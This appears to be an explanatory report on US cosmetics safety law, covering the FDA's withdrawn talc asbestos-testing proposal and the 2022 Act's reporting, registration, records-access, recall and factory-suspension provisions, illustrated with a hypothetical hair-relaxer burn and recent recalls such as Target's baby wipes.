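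The FDA published its proposal on December 27, 2024. Manufacturers would have had to test either the talc before using it or the finished cosmetic, and keep records of the tests. If a manufacturer didn't test or didn't keep the records, its product would have counted as adulterated and been illegal to sell, according to *FDA Proposes New Rule on Testing Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. A cosmetic containing any amount of asbestos would also have counted as adulterated. In a dispute like the one with Claire's, the FDA would have had to show only that asbestos was present or that the company had not tested properly.

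On November 28, 2025 the FDA withdrew the proposal. Its reasons appear in FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice signed by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The agency had received 49 comments, which raised several objections:

- The rule would have covered cosmetics that are also drugs, and some commenters expected unintended effects on other consumer products containing talc.
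- Its definition of asbestos included minerals, such as winchite and richterite, that are not on OSHA's list. Commenters wanted the FDA to match the definitions that other federal agencies use.
- Commenters questioned whether the FDA had legal authority to make a failure to test a form of adulteration, or to treat any amount of asbestos as adulteration.

The notice also cites the complexity of asbestos testing, the law on how agencies make rules, and the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" priorities on safe additives.

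The objection about definitions has merit, because a powder could have passed OSHA's definition and failed the FDA's proposed one, which would have invited disputes like the one between Claire's and the agency. The legal objections matter too, since a rule struck down in court would not protect anyone. But agencies regularly change proposals in response to comments, and the FDA could have narrowed the definition or dropped the disputed kind of adulteration and still required testing. In its notice, the FDA does not explain why it had to withdraw the whole proposal.

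Health advocates said the withdrawal left consumers at continued risk and went against Congress's instruction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FDA drops proposed rule on asbestos testing in cosmetics*. EWG called the rule abandoned and said the FDA's delays raised doubts about its ability to carry out the 2022 Act. However, the FDA says in its notice that it will issue another proposal to meet its legal obligation. It gives no date, and as of July 2026 its page on talc listed no further step. Until a rule takes effect, a company that tests its talc can still rely on X-ray diffraction, the method that found no asbestos in Claire's eye shadow.

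## What the 2022 Act requires and how a recall order works

The talc rule was one small part of the 2022 Act, which President Biden signed on December 29, 2022. Companies still don't need permission to sell a cosmetic, but they now have to register factories, list their products, keep evidence that they are safe and report serious injuries. The Act also lets the FDA demand more of their records and order recalls. FDA's *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA)* calls the Act the most significant expansion of the agency's authority over cosmetics since 1938.

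Most of the new provisions are in sections 604 to 614 of the amended 1938 Act, which are sections 364 to 364j of the U.S. Code. To see how they work together, suppose Dana straightens her hair at home with a relaxer, a cream containing a strong alkali, and finds blisters on her scalp the next morning. The company named on the jar has a few million dollars in yearly sales and pays an outside factory to make the cream.

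### Dana's complaint

Dana looks at the jar to find out whom to tell. Since December 29, 2024, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* has required a cosmetic's label to give at least one way to report harm to the company: a US address, a US phone number, or electronic contact information such as a website. A cosmetic with none of these counts as misbranded. The label doesn't have to mention the FDA, so Dana will probably contact the company, as most people who complained about WEN seem to have done.

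The company now has to pass on a serious complaint. This duty falls on the "responsible person", the Act's term for the manufacturer, packer or distributor whose name is on the label. Here that is the company, even though it has never handled the cream. Neither the factory nor the shop that sold the jar has this duty. If Dana complains only in a review on the shop's website, the company may never hear about the burn, and the Act does not require it to search for complaints.

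Dana's injury has to count as a serious adverse event. That means an adverse event that results in any of these outcomes:

- death or a life-threatening experience;
- a stay in hospital;
- a persistent or significant disability or incapacity;
- a birth defect;
- an infection;
- significant disfigurement, which includes serious and persistent rashes, second- or third-degree burns, significant hair loss, and a persistent or significant change in appearance.

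An event also counts if, on reasonable medical judgment, the person needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

Blisters are a typical sign of a second-degree burn, so Dana's injury qualifies even if she never sees a doctor. A scalp that was red and sore for a day probably would not qualify. Significant hair loss is also on the list, so the makers of WEN would have had to forward many of the complaints they did not share.

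Disfigurement counts only if it was unintended and happened under customary or usual conditions of use. If Dana left the cream on for an hour instead of the 15 minutes on the label, the company could argue that her burn falls outside the definition. But many customers probably lose track of time, which would make it customary to leave the cream on somewhat too long. The definition sets no such condition for infections, so the company would have to report an infected burn however long she left the cream on.

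The company makes this judgment first, often through whoever answers the phone. A company that asked only the questions Senator Collins heard, about emergency rooms and doctors, would miss Dana's blisters. The Act doesn't require companies to ask better questions, and a company that asks less will learn of fewer serious events. As a partial safeguard, the company must keep records of every adverse event report it receives, serious or not, and let FDA staff read them during an inspection.

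### Fifteen business days and one year

If Dana calls on Monday, March 2, 2026, the company has until Monday, March 23 to report the burn to the FDA. The U.S. Code's *§ 364a. Adverse events* allows 15 business days from when the company receives the complaint, even if it has not yet worked out what caused the burn. The company can report electronically or on paper, and it must enclose a copy of the label, which helps the FDA identify the product and see what directions Dana had. The reporting duty became enforceable on December 29, 2023, according to FDA (2023), a year before labels had to carry contact details.

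The first report may contain little more than the fact that a customer's scalp blistered. For one year after sending it, the company must also report any new and important medical information it receives about the case within 15 business days. If Dana's dermatologist writes to the company on September 14 that the burn has left a permanent scar, the company must tell the FDA by October 5. If the letter arrives in April 2027, the company can keep it on file without reporting it.

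A year is long enough to follow most burns but less suitable for illnesses that develop slowly. However, the Act sets no limit on how long after using a product someone can first complain, so a woman who blames a cancer on a cosmetic she used 20 years ago could still trigger a report. The company would probably have discarded any related complaints by then, because it must keep its records for only six years.

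Congress also told the FDA to develop systems that let a company combine duplicate complaints and later medical information in a single report. This would reduce the kind of double counting that made the WEN complaints hard to interpret. The agency publishes cosmetic reports on a searchable dashboard but must first remove information that identifies the patient. It can issue regulations that exempt companies from parts of the reporting duty if this would not significantly harm public health.

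If Dana had developed a severe rash, the cause might have been one of the many substances that can make up a fragrance. If the FDA has reasonable grounds to suspect the fragrance, it can ask the company in writing for a list of the fragrance's ingredients, and the company must supply it within 30 days. The agency must withhold the list when it answers public records requests.

### What a report admits

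Under the Act, the company's report of the burn "shall not be construed as an admission" that its relaxer caused or contributed to the injury. The company can attach a statement that the report is not an admission, and the FDA must include that statement if it releases the report.

This protection fits the low threshold for reporting. Dana's burn only has to be associated with the relaxer to be reportable, so some reports will concern injuries with another cause. A company would have more reason to delay or argue if every report counted as an admission of fault.

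Dana can still sue the company for damages under state law, and the public version of the report may help her lawyer find similar cases. Companies therefore still have some reason to classify borderline complaints as minor, so it is important that the FDA can see the full complaint records.

### From one burn to a bad batch

The FDA can't tell from one blistered scalp whether Dana has unusually sensitive skin or the factory put too much alkali into thousands of jars. To find out which is more likely, the agency needs to know where the cream was made and what else the factory makes.

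The U.S. Code's *§ 364c. Registration and product listing* requires anyone who owns or operates a factory making cosmetics for the US market to register it with the FDA. The registration gives the factory's address and contact details, the brand names of its products, their categories and the responsible person for each. For a foreign factory, it must also name a contact for the factory's US agent. Owners must renew the registration every two years and report changes within 60 days. A new factory must register within 60 days of starting production.

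The company must list each product with its name, category and ingredients, and the registration number of every factory that makes it. Suppose Dana's factory sells the same relaxer to two other brands. Each company might receive one or two complaints and see nothing unusual. The FDA could connect the complaints through the factory's number and inspect the factory. Under the old voluntary program, the FDA might not have known the factory existed.

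Outsiders can't make the same connection as easily. When the FDA answers public records requests, it must withhold the brand names in a factory's registration and the factory numbers in a product's listing. A journalist who noticed similar complaints about three brands might have no official record showing that the same factory made all three.

The records also have gaps that matter for a case like Dana's. A company has 120 days after first selling a product to list it, so a new relaxer can be on sale for almost four months before the FDA has any record of it. Companies update listings only once a year, so if this company changed its recipe in February, the FDA's ingredient list could be out of date when Dana called in March. The list gives the ingredients' names but not their amounts, so doubling the alkali would leave it unchanged. A warehouse that only stores and ships cosmetics does not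 have to register, even though poor storage could spoil them.

Neither a listing nor an injury report has to include the number of jars the company has sold. The Act therefore gives the FDA a better count of reported injuries, but not the number of people or uses it needs to turn that count into a rate.

Congress set a deadline of December 29, 2023 for registering existing factories and listing existing products, but the FDA postponed enforcement until July 1, 2024, as Kolton, Meyer and Gottfried explain in *FDA Delays Enforcement of Cosmetic Product Facility Registration and Listing Requirements*.

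### The safety file and the factory's methods

The company must also have adequate evidence that the relaxer is safe and keep records of that evidence. Under the Act, evidence is adequate if qualified experts would consider it "sufficient to support a reasonable certainty" that the product is safe. A product is safe if it does not injure people who use it as the label directs or in the customary way. Minor, short-lived irritation in some users does not by itself make an ingredient unsafe.

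A convincing file for Dana's relaxer would probably include evidence of how the cream affects skin when used at the strength and for the time stated on the label. As before the reform, the FDA does not require any specific test, and the company does not have to submit the file before selling the jar.

Since December 29, 2023, a cosmetic without an adequate safety file has counted as adulterated, under a change in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2022). Before the reform, such a product only needed a warning on its label. The FDA can now act against a company because its safety evidence is inadequate, without first proving that an ingredient is harmful. Makers of coal-tar hair dyes must also keep safety records, but those records do not have to meet the Act's standard if the dye otherwise complies with the law.

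A good safety file would not protect Dana if the factory made the cream badly. The studies might show that a relaxer with 2 percent alkali is safe, but a worker who misreads a scale could produce a batch with 4 percent. Section 606 requires the FDA to set binding rules on good manufacturing practice, which normally cover things like cleanliness, equipment and batch records. A cosmetic made in breach of those rules also counts as adulterated.

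Congress left the FDA to write the manufacturing rules, with a proposal due by December 29, 2024 and a final version a year later. The agency must consult consumer organizations and manufacturers, including small ones, and must simplify the requirements for smaller businesses where appropriate. The rules may let inspectors read the records that show whether a factory complied. In this case, those records could reveal the misread scale.

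The Act required the FDA to propose another rule by late June 2024, this one identifying the fragrance substances that cause allergies so that companies can name them on labels. Companies must already state prominently on the label when a product is meant only for licensed professionals, such as hairdressers, a warning that might have kept Dana from using a salon-strength relaxer at home.

### Which records the FDA can read

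The FDA has two main ways to see the company's files, each requiring a different level of suspicion. During an ordinary inspection, authorized staff can read the records of adverse events without any suspicion about the relaxer. The FDA therefore depends less on a company's cooperation to discover complaints like those about WEN.

The FDA can see the rest of the files, including the safety evidence, only if it reasonably believes that the product is likely to be adulterated in a way that threatens serious harm or death. It must then give written notice, after which its staff can read and copy all records relating to the product. They can also demand records on other products that they reasonably believe are likely to have the same problem, such as the two other brands of relaxer from Dana's factory.

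The U.S. Code's *§ 364g. Mandatory recall authority* is on the same page as the limits on this access. The power does not extend to:

- recipes or formulas;
- financial and pricing data;
- most personnel data, apart from the qualifications of technical and professional staff;
- research data, except evidence of safety;
- sales data, except records of shipments.

The exception for safety evidence matters most in a dispute like the one over WEN. If the agency held the belief the Act requires, it could now demand the studies that EWG accused Guthy-Renker of withholding. It could also use shipment records to estimate how many people had used a suspect product, although shipped products may sit unsold for months.

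Companies understandably want to protect their recipes, which can be among their most valuable secrets. But in Dana's case, the recipe would show how much alkali the factory meant to add. Inspectors might find that amount in manufacturing records, or they could buy a jar and measure the alkali themselves. The measurement would be better evidence of what reached Dana's scalp, though it could not show whether the excess was a mistake or part of the recipe.

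The threshold creates a harder problem, because the FDA must suspect that a product is dangerous before it can see the safety file, which it may need to decide whether the product is dangerous. A cluster of burns could justify that suspicion, but if a contaminated eye shadow had not made anyone ill, the agency would have to rely on laboratory tests, as it did with Claire's. The FDA has published draft guidance on using its power to see records, *FDA Records Access Authority for Cosmetics Products*.

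### Small companies and products that are also drugs

A company doesn't have to register, list its products or follow the manufacturing rules if its US cosmetics sales averaged less than $1 million a year over the previous three years, adjusted for inflation. Without the inflation adjustment, a company with sales of $700,000, $900,000 and $1.3 million would qualify, because its average is about $967,000.

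The exemption does not apply to businesses that make or process any of these higher-risk products:

- products that regularly touch the moist lining of the eye;
- products that people inject;
- products for internal use;
- products meant to change someone's appearance for more than 24 hours, if customers do not normally remove them.

A relaxer seems to belong to the last group, since its effect lasts until the hair grows out. The factory that made Dana's jar would therefore have to register no matter how little it sold. It is less clear whether a small company that only puts its name on the jar has to list the relaxer, since it could argue that it doesn't make or process it. The FDA would still find the company's name in the factory's registration.

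Cosmetics that are also drugs or medical devices have a separate, much broader exemption because drug or device rules apply to them instead. The table compares the two exemptions.

| Provision | Exempt small business | Cosmetic that is also a drug or device |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious adverse events | Applies, with records kept for three years instead of six | Does not apply |
| Manufacturing rules | Does not apply | Does not apply |
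| Factory registration and product listing | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Safety substantiation | Applies | Does not apply |
| Contact details on the label | Applies | Does not apply |
| Labels for fragrance allergens and professional use | Applies | Applies |
| FDA access to a suspect product's records | Applies | Does not apply |
| Recall by government order | Applies | Does not apply |

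Small companies may struggle with paperwork that large ones handle easily, which is a reasonable argument for exempting them. But a small factory can also make a bad batch, and it may have less equipment to detect it. If a small shampoo brand reported a serious injury, the FDA would know the brand from the label but might have to ask where the shampoo was made.

The FDA could use the new power to order a recall of a lipstick, but not of the same lipstick sold as a sunscreen, because the second exemption excludes cosmetics that are also drugs. Unless one of its other recall powers applies, the FDA may have to persuade the company to remove the sunscreen lipstick or go to court.

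### Which state laws survive

Section 614 overrides any state or local requirement that differs from the federal one on the Act's main subjects: registration and listing, manufacturing practice, records, recalls, adverse event reporting and safety substantiation. A state could not, for example, require companies to report burns within five days. National companies benefit from having one set of duties, but states cannot try stricter rules in these areas.

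States can still ban an ingredient or limit its amount. The Act leaves in place laws like California's ban on formaldehyde in personal care products, and any state could also prohibit talc or cap the alkali in relaxers. States can keep requirements that companies report ingredients to them if those requirements existed when Congress passed the Act. A new reporting requirement may be open to challenge because it could conflict with the federal rules on listing.

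The Act's effect on state law is less clear where the FDA has not yet written a rule. The Act displaces state laws that differ from "any requirement applicable" under the federal cosmetics provisions. A state could argue that no manufacturing requirement applies until the FDA issues one. A company could reply that Congress meant to reserve the whole subject for the federal government. The wording gives the state some support, but a court would have to decide.

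### From a request to a recall order

Suppose that by June the FDA has 20 reports of burns from the relaxer. Inspectors find that the factory put twice the intended amount of alkali into one batch, and laboratory tests of several jars confirm it. The company blames customers for leaving the cream on too long and keeps selling it.

Before it can order a recall, the FDA must conclude that there is a reasonable probability that the relaxer is adulterated or misbranded, and a reasonable probability that using it or being exposed to it will cause death or serious harm to health. The excess alkali supports a finding of adulteration because it may injure people who use the relaxer normally, and the burns support a finding that serious harm is reasonably probable.

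The FDA explained how it would apply these tests in draft guidance titled *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Cosmetics Recalls*. FDA (2025) announced the draft on December 18, 2025, so the December 2026 date on its cover is a misprint. The agency has since finalized the guidance, as Ritter reported. Such guidance does not bind the FDA or companies, and it can't change the steps that Congress set. The draft added little to those steps. *FDA Explains Its Mandatory Cosmetics Recall Authority*, by the law firm Wiley, describes it as adhering closely to the language of the Act.

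The FDA must first give the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the relaxer voluntarily. Under the draft, the FDA makes this offer in writing. The Act does not specify how long the company gets, so the FDA can set a short deadline for a dangerous product. Suppose the FDA writes on Monday, June 1 and asks for action within a week.

If the company does nothing, the FDA can order it on June 8 to stop distributing the relaxer immediately. This first order stops new shipments but does not yet recall the jars already sold. Dana and other customers still have the cream, just as people keep the copies of an open-weight AI model they have already downloaded.

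The FDA can require the company to notify the factory, importers, shops and the public about the first order. It can also issue its own warning, as it did with Claire's. This warning could help existing customers most, since the FDA doesn't have to wait for the rest of the procedure before issuing it.

The company then gets an opportunity for an informal hearing on whether the evidence justifies the order. The hearing must take place within 10 days of the order (by June 18 in this example). The draft refers to what happens "if a hearing is granted", which suggests the FDA believes it can decline a request. At a hearing, the company could challenge the laboratory's method or argue that the tested jars came from a batch it never sold.

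After this opportunity, the FDA has to do one of three things:

- vacate the order, if the evidence does not support it;
- continue the ban on distribution until a stated date;
- amend the order to require a recall, with a timetable, instructions on whom to notify and a schedule of progress reports.

The Act sets no deadline for this decision. A company that stopped selling on June 8 could therefore spend weeks under the first order without knowing whether it had to recall the jars. If the hearing took place on the tenth day, a compulsory recall would have taken longer than the week it took Claire's to give in to publicity. The FDA's new power probably does more to persuade companies to act before they are ordered to than to speed up contested cases. The FDA expects most recalls to remain voluntary.

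The Act gives the power to order a recall, or vacate a recall order, to the health secretary, who can delegate it only to the Commissioner, the head of the FDA. The restriction mentions only recalls, so another official could apparently sign the first order to stop distribution. Limiting who can order a recall protects companies against hasty recalls by junior staff, but it also means that a recall has to compete for the Commissioner's attention with medicines, food and everything else the FDA regulates.

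After ordering a recall, the FDA must ensure that a press release names the relaxer and describes the risk. Where practical, the release should also tell customers which similar products are unaffected. This could have helped owners of the Claire's compact powder, for which the FDA published two different lot numbers. The agency must also alert consumers and shops as appropriate, and post a picture of the product on its website if one is available.

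If the company still refuses, it commits a prohibited act, and the government can seek an injunction, prosecute the company or both. The FDA may still end up in court, but it will have a formal order and a record of the evidence behind it. If the company complies, the recall generally ends when the FDA concludes that the company has made reasonable efforts and that the jars are probably off the market. The FDA then confirms this in writing.

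### What can support a recall

The draft guidance lists several kinds of evidence that the FDA may consider:

- significant safety problems that inspectors observe at a factory;
- tests of ingredients, finished products or swabs from the factory;
- studies suggesting that the product has already caused disease or injury;
- the vulnerability of the people who normally use it, such as infants or pregnant women;
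- data on serious adverse events;
- complaints from consumers and businesses;
- the company's failure to stop distribution or recall the product voluntarily.

The last item, the company's refusal to recall the product, differs from the rest because it is better treated as a reason an order is necessary than as evidence that the product is harmful. Refusing does not make a relaxer more dangerous, and an innocent company might refuse because it trusts its own tests.

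No item is compulsory, so the FDA does not need a fixed number of injuries before it acts. A reportable injury also does not always justify a recall. The FDA says in the draft that some outcomes that make an event serious may also meet the level of risk needed for a recall, depending on the circumstances. For example, a company would have to report a single infection linked to a moisturizer, but that infection might not show that the product is likely to hurt anyone else.

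Even with these powers, the FDA might have struggled to meet the first test for WEN, since it had found neither contamination nor misbranding. It could now demand the safety studies and, if they were inadequate, treat the conditioner as adulterated. But that would satisfy only the first test, and the company could still argue at a hearing that nobody had shown the conditioner caused hair loss.

Asbestos in make-up raises a different difficulty. The first test would be fairly easy to meet with laboratory results, but the second depends on what "reasonable probability" refers to. Suppose that a million children use an eye shadow and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of developing cancer from it. Any one child will almost certainly escape, yet the expected number of cancers is 10:

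1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

The product is therefore very likely to seriously harm somebody. Neither the Act nor the draft specifies whether the FDA should consider the risk to one user or to all users together. Considering all users together makes more sense for a law meant to protect public health, because the single-user reading would leave widely used products on sale even when they were almost certain to kill some of their users. A company facing a recall would have good reason to argue for the single-user reading.

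### Closing a factory

A recall removes a product from the market, while suspending a factory's registration stops sales of everything the factory makes. If a worker misweighed the alkali once, a recall of that batch should be enough. If the factory uses faulty scales for every cream, suspension makes more sense.

To suspend a factory's registration, the FDA must determine that a cosmetic made there has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It must also reasonably believe that other products from the factory may have the same problem, either because it can't isolate the failure to particular products or because the failure is widespread. During the suspension, nobody may put cosmetics from that factory on the US market, but removing products from people's homes requires a recall.

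The factory gets more warning than a company facing an order to stop distribution. The FDA must first notify the factory of its reasons and give it five business days to submit a plan to fix the problem. If the FDA then suspends the registration, it must offer an informal hearing within another five business days, unless both sides agree on a different time. If the FDA upholds the suspension, the factory must submit a corrective plan, which the FDA must normally review within 14 business days. As with recalls, only the Commissioner can make or reverse the decision.

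This extra caution is sensible because a suspension can halt many harmless products along with the dangerous one. Dana's factory might have to stop making shampoo for a dozen unrelated brands. The FDA also can't use this power against a small soap-free cleanser business that is exempt from registering, because the business has no registration to suspend. The agency would have to use a recall order or go to court.

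## What the 2022 Act has achieved so far

The FDA now knows much more about who makes cosmetics and what they sell. By May 2026, companies had registered more than 15,000 factories and listed more than 1 million products. They were also reporting over three times as many adverse events as before the 2022 Act. It is harder to tell whether cosmetics have become safer. The FDA is also late with several rules Congress told it to write.

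### Factories, products and reports

These figures come from the FDA's chief scientist, Steven Kozlowski, in *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*. The table compares them with the totals from the old Voluntary Cosmetic Registration Program.

| Measure | Before the Act | May 2026 | New total ÷ old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered factories | 5,176 | over 15,000 | about 2.9 |
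| Listed products | 35,102 | over 1 million | about 28 |
| Adverse events reported by industry | no total given | no total given | more than 3 |

The number of registered factories nearly tripled, which roughly fits the FDA's earlier estimate that about a third of manufacturers filed ingredient statements. The number of reported products grew far more, from about 7 per registered factory to about 67, so many companies in the voluntary program had probably reported only a few of their products.

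If a contaminated batch turns up, the FDA should now find it easier to trace the factory and see what else it makes. But a factory can register without an inspection, and a company can list a product without showing the FDA any evidence that it is safe. The new registration and listing totals therefore measure how much of the market the FDA knows about.

The rise in injury reports is also hard to interpret. Suppose cosmetics seriously injured 1,000 people a year before the reform and companies reported 10 percent of the cases, or 100. If injuries then fell to 700 and companies reported half of them, the FDA would receive 350 reports. It would also receive 350 if injuries rose to 1,400 and companies reported a quarter of them. Reports could therefore more than triple whether cosmetics had become safer or more dangerous.

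Kozlowski is very likely right that the earlier count was lower because reporting was voluntary. After WEN, a legal duty to report could be expected to produce new reports. However, a threefold rise could mean a few hundred extra reports or many thousands, depending on the starting number. The average of 396 events a year from 2004 to 2016 cannot be used as that number because it covers reports from consumers and health professionals, not companies.

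### The public dashboard

The FDA opened a dashboard of adverse event reports for cosmetics on September 12, 2025. According to FDA (2025), it combines companies' mandatory reports of serious events with voluntary reports from consumers, health professionals, salon workers and others. The agency updates it daily. Users can search by product or type of reaction, filter the results by date and severity, and download them. In March 2026 the FDA began merging it into a single system that also covers medicines, food, tobacco and other products.

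Neither Kozlowski nor the FDA's launch announcement gives the total number of reports, though anyone can download them and count. The same injury might appear twice, once reported by the customer and once by the company. Anyone comparing years would also have to separate mandatory reports from voluntary ones to avoid mistaking the effect of the new law for a change in the products.

The FDA warns that it has not verified the reports, that publishing one does not mean it has concluded the product caused the harm, and that the data do not indicate how safe a product is. As with the varieties of WEN, the product with the most reports may simply have the most users.

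Publishing the reports may also change how many the FDA receives. Kozlowski expects the dashboard to encourage more detailed and complete reports from the public. The law firm Kelley Drye's advice to companies, *FDA Signals Increased Cosmetics Oversight through MoCRA Implementation and Other Regulatory Efforts*, points out that plaintiffs' lawyers, consumer groups and competitors can also use the dashboard. Any lawsuits that follow could prompt more reports, as the talc class action did in 2015.

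### Searching a million listings for PFAS

The product listings have already let the FDA complete a study that Congress had asked for and that would barely have been possible before. It concerned PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and oil and persist in the environment. Manufacturers add some of them to make-up and lotions to smooth the skin or change the product's texture. Some PFAS are linked to liver damage, some cancers and weaker responses to some vaccines, but the family is so varied that evidence about one chemical may be of little use in judging another.

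FDA's *Report on the Use of PFAS in Cosmetic Products and Associated Risks* (2025) describes how the agency chose which PFAS to review. Staff searched an international dictionary of cosmetic ingredients for names containing "fluoro" and kept the 176 substances that met a chemical definition of PFAS. They added one more, polyvinylidene fluoride, after seeing it in a Swedish government study. The search had missed it, presumably because its name contains "fluoride" rather than "fluoro".

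The FDA then looked for the 177 substances in the 430,134 products that companies had listed by August 30, 2024, and found 51 of the substances in 1,744 products (0.41 percent). More than half of these products were eye shadows, eyeliners, face powders, foundations, and creams for the face and neck. It reviewed the 25 substances that appeared in at least ten products each, which made up over 96 percent of the PFAS use it had found.

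To judge a substance, the agency tried to compare the amount that could cause harm with the amount that reaches a user's body:

margin of exposure = threshold dose from toxicity studies ÷ estimated dose from using the product

If the threshold were 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and a lotion delivered 0.1, the margin would be 500. A larger margin is more reassuring. The calculation needs both numbers, and the FDA lacked critical toxicity data for most of the 25 substances. It also had little information on how much of each substance passes through the skin or how much companies put into their products. The Act contributes to that last gap because listings name ingredients without giving amounts.

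The FDA could not determine whether 19 of the 25 substances were safe. It had low concern about five, including PTFE (Teflon), the most common of the 25, which appeared in 490 products. It found a potential safety concern with one, perfluorohexylethyl triethoxysilane, at the highest concentration used in body lotion. The FDA's counts for each substance add up to 1,904 uses in listed products, and the 19 unresolved substances account for 1,116 of these, or 59 percent.

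This finding raises the question of whether companies that use the 19 substances have adequate evidence that their products are safe, as the Act requires. It does not show that the substances are harmful. The FDA's sources were published studies, assessments by official and scientific bodies, and a European chemicals database. Companies may have unpublished studies that would fill the gaps, or they may be relying on evidence that the FDA would find inadequate. The FDA could read their safety files to find out only if it already had grounds to suspect a serious danger, and a lack of published data probably would not be enough.

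The search also missed products from small businesses that are exempt from listing. It covered only PFAS that companies add on purpose, not those that enter as impurities or form when other ingredients break down. The total of 1,744 is probably out of date, because companies have more than doubled the number of listings since August 2024. Even so, the FDA would have had less than a tenth as many products to search under the old program, which had 35,102.

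A search like this works best for ingredients that companies are willing to declare. In 2025 the FDA found several gel nail polish removers containing methylene chloride, which it had banned from cosmetics in 1989. A seller who knowingly uses a banned chemical has a reason to leave it off the list, so the agency still has to buy products and test them.

### Target's baby wipes

On June 4, 2026, the retailer Target recalled two kinds of baby wipes sold under its own Up & Up brand (Target, 2026). Customers had complained that the wipes were discolored, and FDA tests had found the bacteria *Burkholderia cepacia* complex and *Burkholderia gladioli* in samples. Target and Sapro Temizlik Urunleri, which made the wipes, had also received reports of skin irritation, eye irritation and infections. The reports were still under investigation when Target announced the recall.

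The bacteria pose little risk to most healthy people. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told parents in its *Recall Questions and Answers* that most healthy children who had used the wipes and felt well would not need treatment. Newborns and people with weak immune systems are more vulnerable, because an infection can spread into the blood and become life-threatening. *Burkholderia cepacia* can also resist antibiotics, according to KTVU's *Target baby wipes recalled for serious bacteria risk* (2026).

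The dates that Target made public give this timeline:

- **November 7, 2025:** the earliest manufacturing date on the recalled fragrance-free wipes.
- **December 29 and 30, 2025:** the manufacturing dates on the recalled cucumber-scented wipes.
- **May 5, 2026:** the latest manufacturing date on the recalled fragrance-free wipes.
- **June 4, 2026:** Target announces the recall.

The recall came almost seven months after the first of these dates, but customers would have had the wipes for less time than that, because the packs first had to reach the shops. The packs made in those six months may not all have contained bacteria, since Target may have chosen a wide range of dates to be safe.

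Target did not say when the first complaint arrived, how many complaints it and Sapro received, when either company told the FDA about an infection, or when the FDA ran its tests. Without these dates, it is impossible to judge how well the new reporting duty worked. If Target first heard of an infection in early May and the FDA had test results by the end of the month, the system worked quickly, but if Target heard of one in January, there was a delay of several months. The dashboard might help settle this, because users can look up reports by product and date.

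The Act could have allowed some delay even if everyone obeyed it. The 15-business-day limit for reporting an infection probably applied to Target, not Sapro, because the wipes were Target's own brand. A complaint sent only to Sapro might have taken longer to reach the FDA. A complaint that a wipe was discolored, with no mention of an injury, did not describe an adverse event, so Target would not have had to pass it on, even though the discoloration may have been the earliest sign of contamination.

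Target could limit the recall to certain wipes because their packs carried manufacturing codes. According to the FDA, US law does not require lot numbers on cosmetics. The agency recommends them so that a company can tell whether to recall some lots or all of them. A company that prints no codes may have to recall everything or guess which packs are affected.

### Has the FDA ever ordered a recall?

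Target's recall was voluntary, and the FDA does not appear to have ordered a recall of any cosmetic since Congress gave it that power. An order would be hard to miss, because the FDA must make sure that a press release names the product. Kozlowski's list of achievements includes draft guidance on the recall power but no recall order. An order to stop distribution, the step before a compulsory recall, would be easier to overlook, because the FDA decides case by case whether the company must tell the public.

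One explanation is that companies agree to recalls without an order because they know the FDA can issue one, which leaves them less to gain from refusing. The wipes case fits this explanation reasonably well. The FDA would have had a strong case for an order, because it had laboratory results, the users were mostly babies, and Target itself warned of life-threatening infections.

But Target had good reasons to recall contaminated baby wipes even if the FDA could not have ordered it to. Companies also recalled cosmetics voluntarily before 2022, as Justice did with its make-up in 2017. More recent recalls are weak evidence for the same reason. Kao USA (2026) recalled some lots of an Oribe shampoo on July 1 because of bacteria. According to Global Cosmetic Industry's *FDA in Action*, Gold Star Distribution recalled all FDA-regulated products from its Minneapolis warehouse in December 2025, including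 cosmetics, after an inspection found rodent and bird droppings. The stock also included food, which the FDA could already order companies to recall before 2022, so the new power over cosmetics was probably not decisive.

The other explanation is that the power is idle, either because the FDA lacks the staff and evidence to use it or because few cases qualify. The agency sorts recalls into three classes by danger. Snow and van Laack (2026) point out in *When FDA Can Make You Recall That Mascara* that the FDA can order a recall only if the danger reaches the level of Class I, the most serious. In Class II, the harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. A cream that gives many people a painful but short-lived rash would probably fall into Class II, so the FDA could not force its maker to recall it.

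Better evidence would come from the cases in which the FDA asked for a recall. If the threat of an order works, companies should refuse less often than they did before 2022 and agree sooner. If the FDA is not using the power, it may rarely have sent the written offer of a voluntary recall that must come before an order. Until figures like these are available, the lack of orders fits both explanations. The power probably adds little to the pressure on a national chain such as Claire's. It would matter more with an obscure seller, but the FDA would first have to find the product and gather evidence against it.

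### Money, staff and overdue rules

Kozlowski writes that the FDA implemented the Act "mostly using existing resources", which suggests that Congress did not fully fund the agency's new duties. The FDA inspected roughly a hundred cosmetics firms a year around 2016. At that rate, it would need about 150 years to visit each of the 15,000 registered factories once. The agency may work faster now, and it can use complaints and listings to decide where to go first, but inspectors are still unlikely to visit most factories often.

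While it was putting the Act into effect, the FDA also moved its Office of Cosmetics and Colors from its food center to the Office of the Chief Scientist in 2024. Kozlowski describes the new location as a better fit for the cosmetics office's core mission. Blessing (2026), a lawyer, writes in *Cosmetics Industry Update* that the move and a change of leadership within the cosmetics office delayed the FDA's work on the Act. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary also left, and Kyle Diamantas became acting Commissioner, but Kelley Drye did not expect this to change the agency's approach to cosmetics much.

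In January 2026, Snow and van Laack wrote that the FDA had missed "all or virtually all deadlines" in the Act. They were surprised that the agency had spent time on recall guidance, which Congress had not asked for, while required rules were late. Guidance is quicker to produce because it is not binding. It may help companies prepare for a recall, but it does not replace a rule on how factories should prevent one.

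The FDA has held an online session to hear from manufacturers and consumer groups about the manufacturing rules. But by late April 2026, four months after the final version was due, it had not proposed any rules and had given no recent indication of when it would, according to Blessing. Such rules could require a factory to test each batch for bacteria and keep the results, which might have caught the contamination in the baby wipes before they were shipped. The FDA can already act against contaminated wipes as adulterated, but for now it has no binding cosmetics rule that would let it fault a factory for skipping the tests if the batch turns out to be clean.

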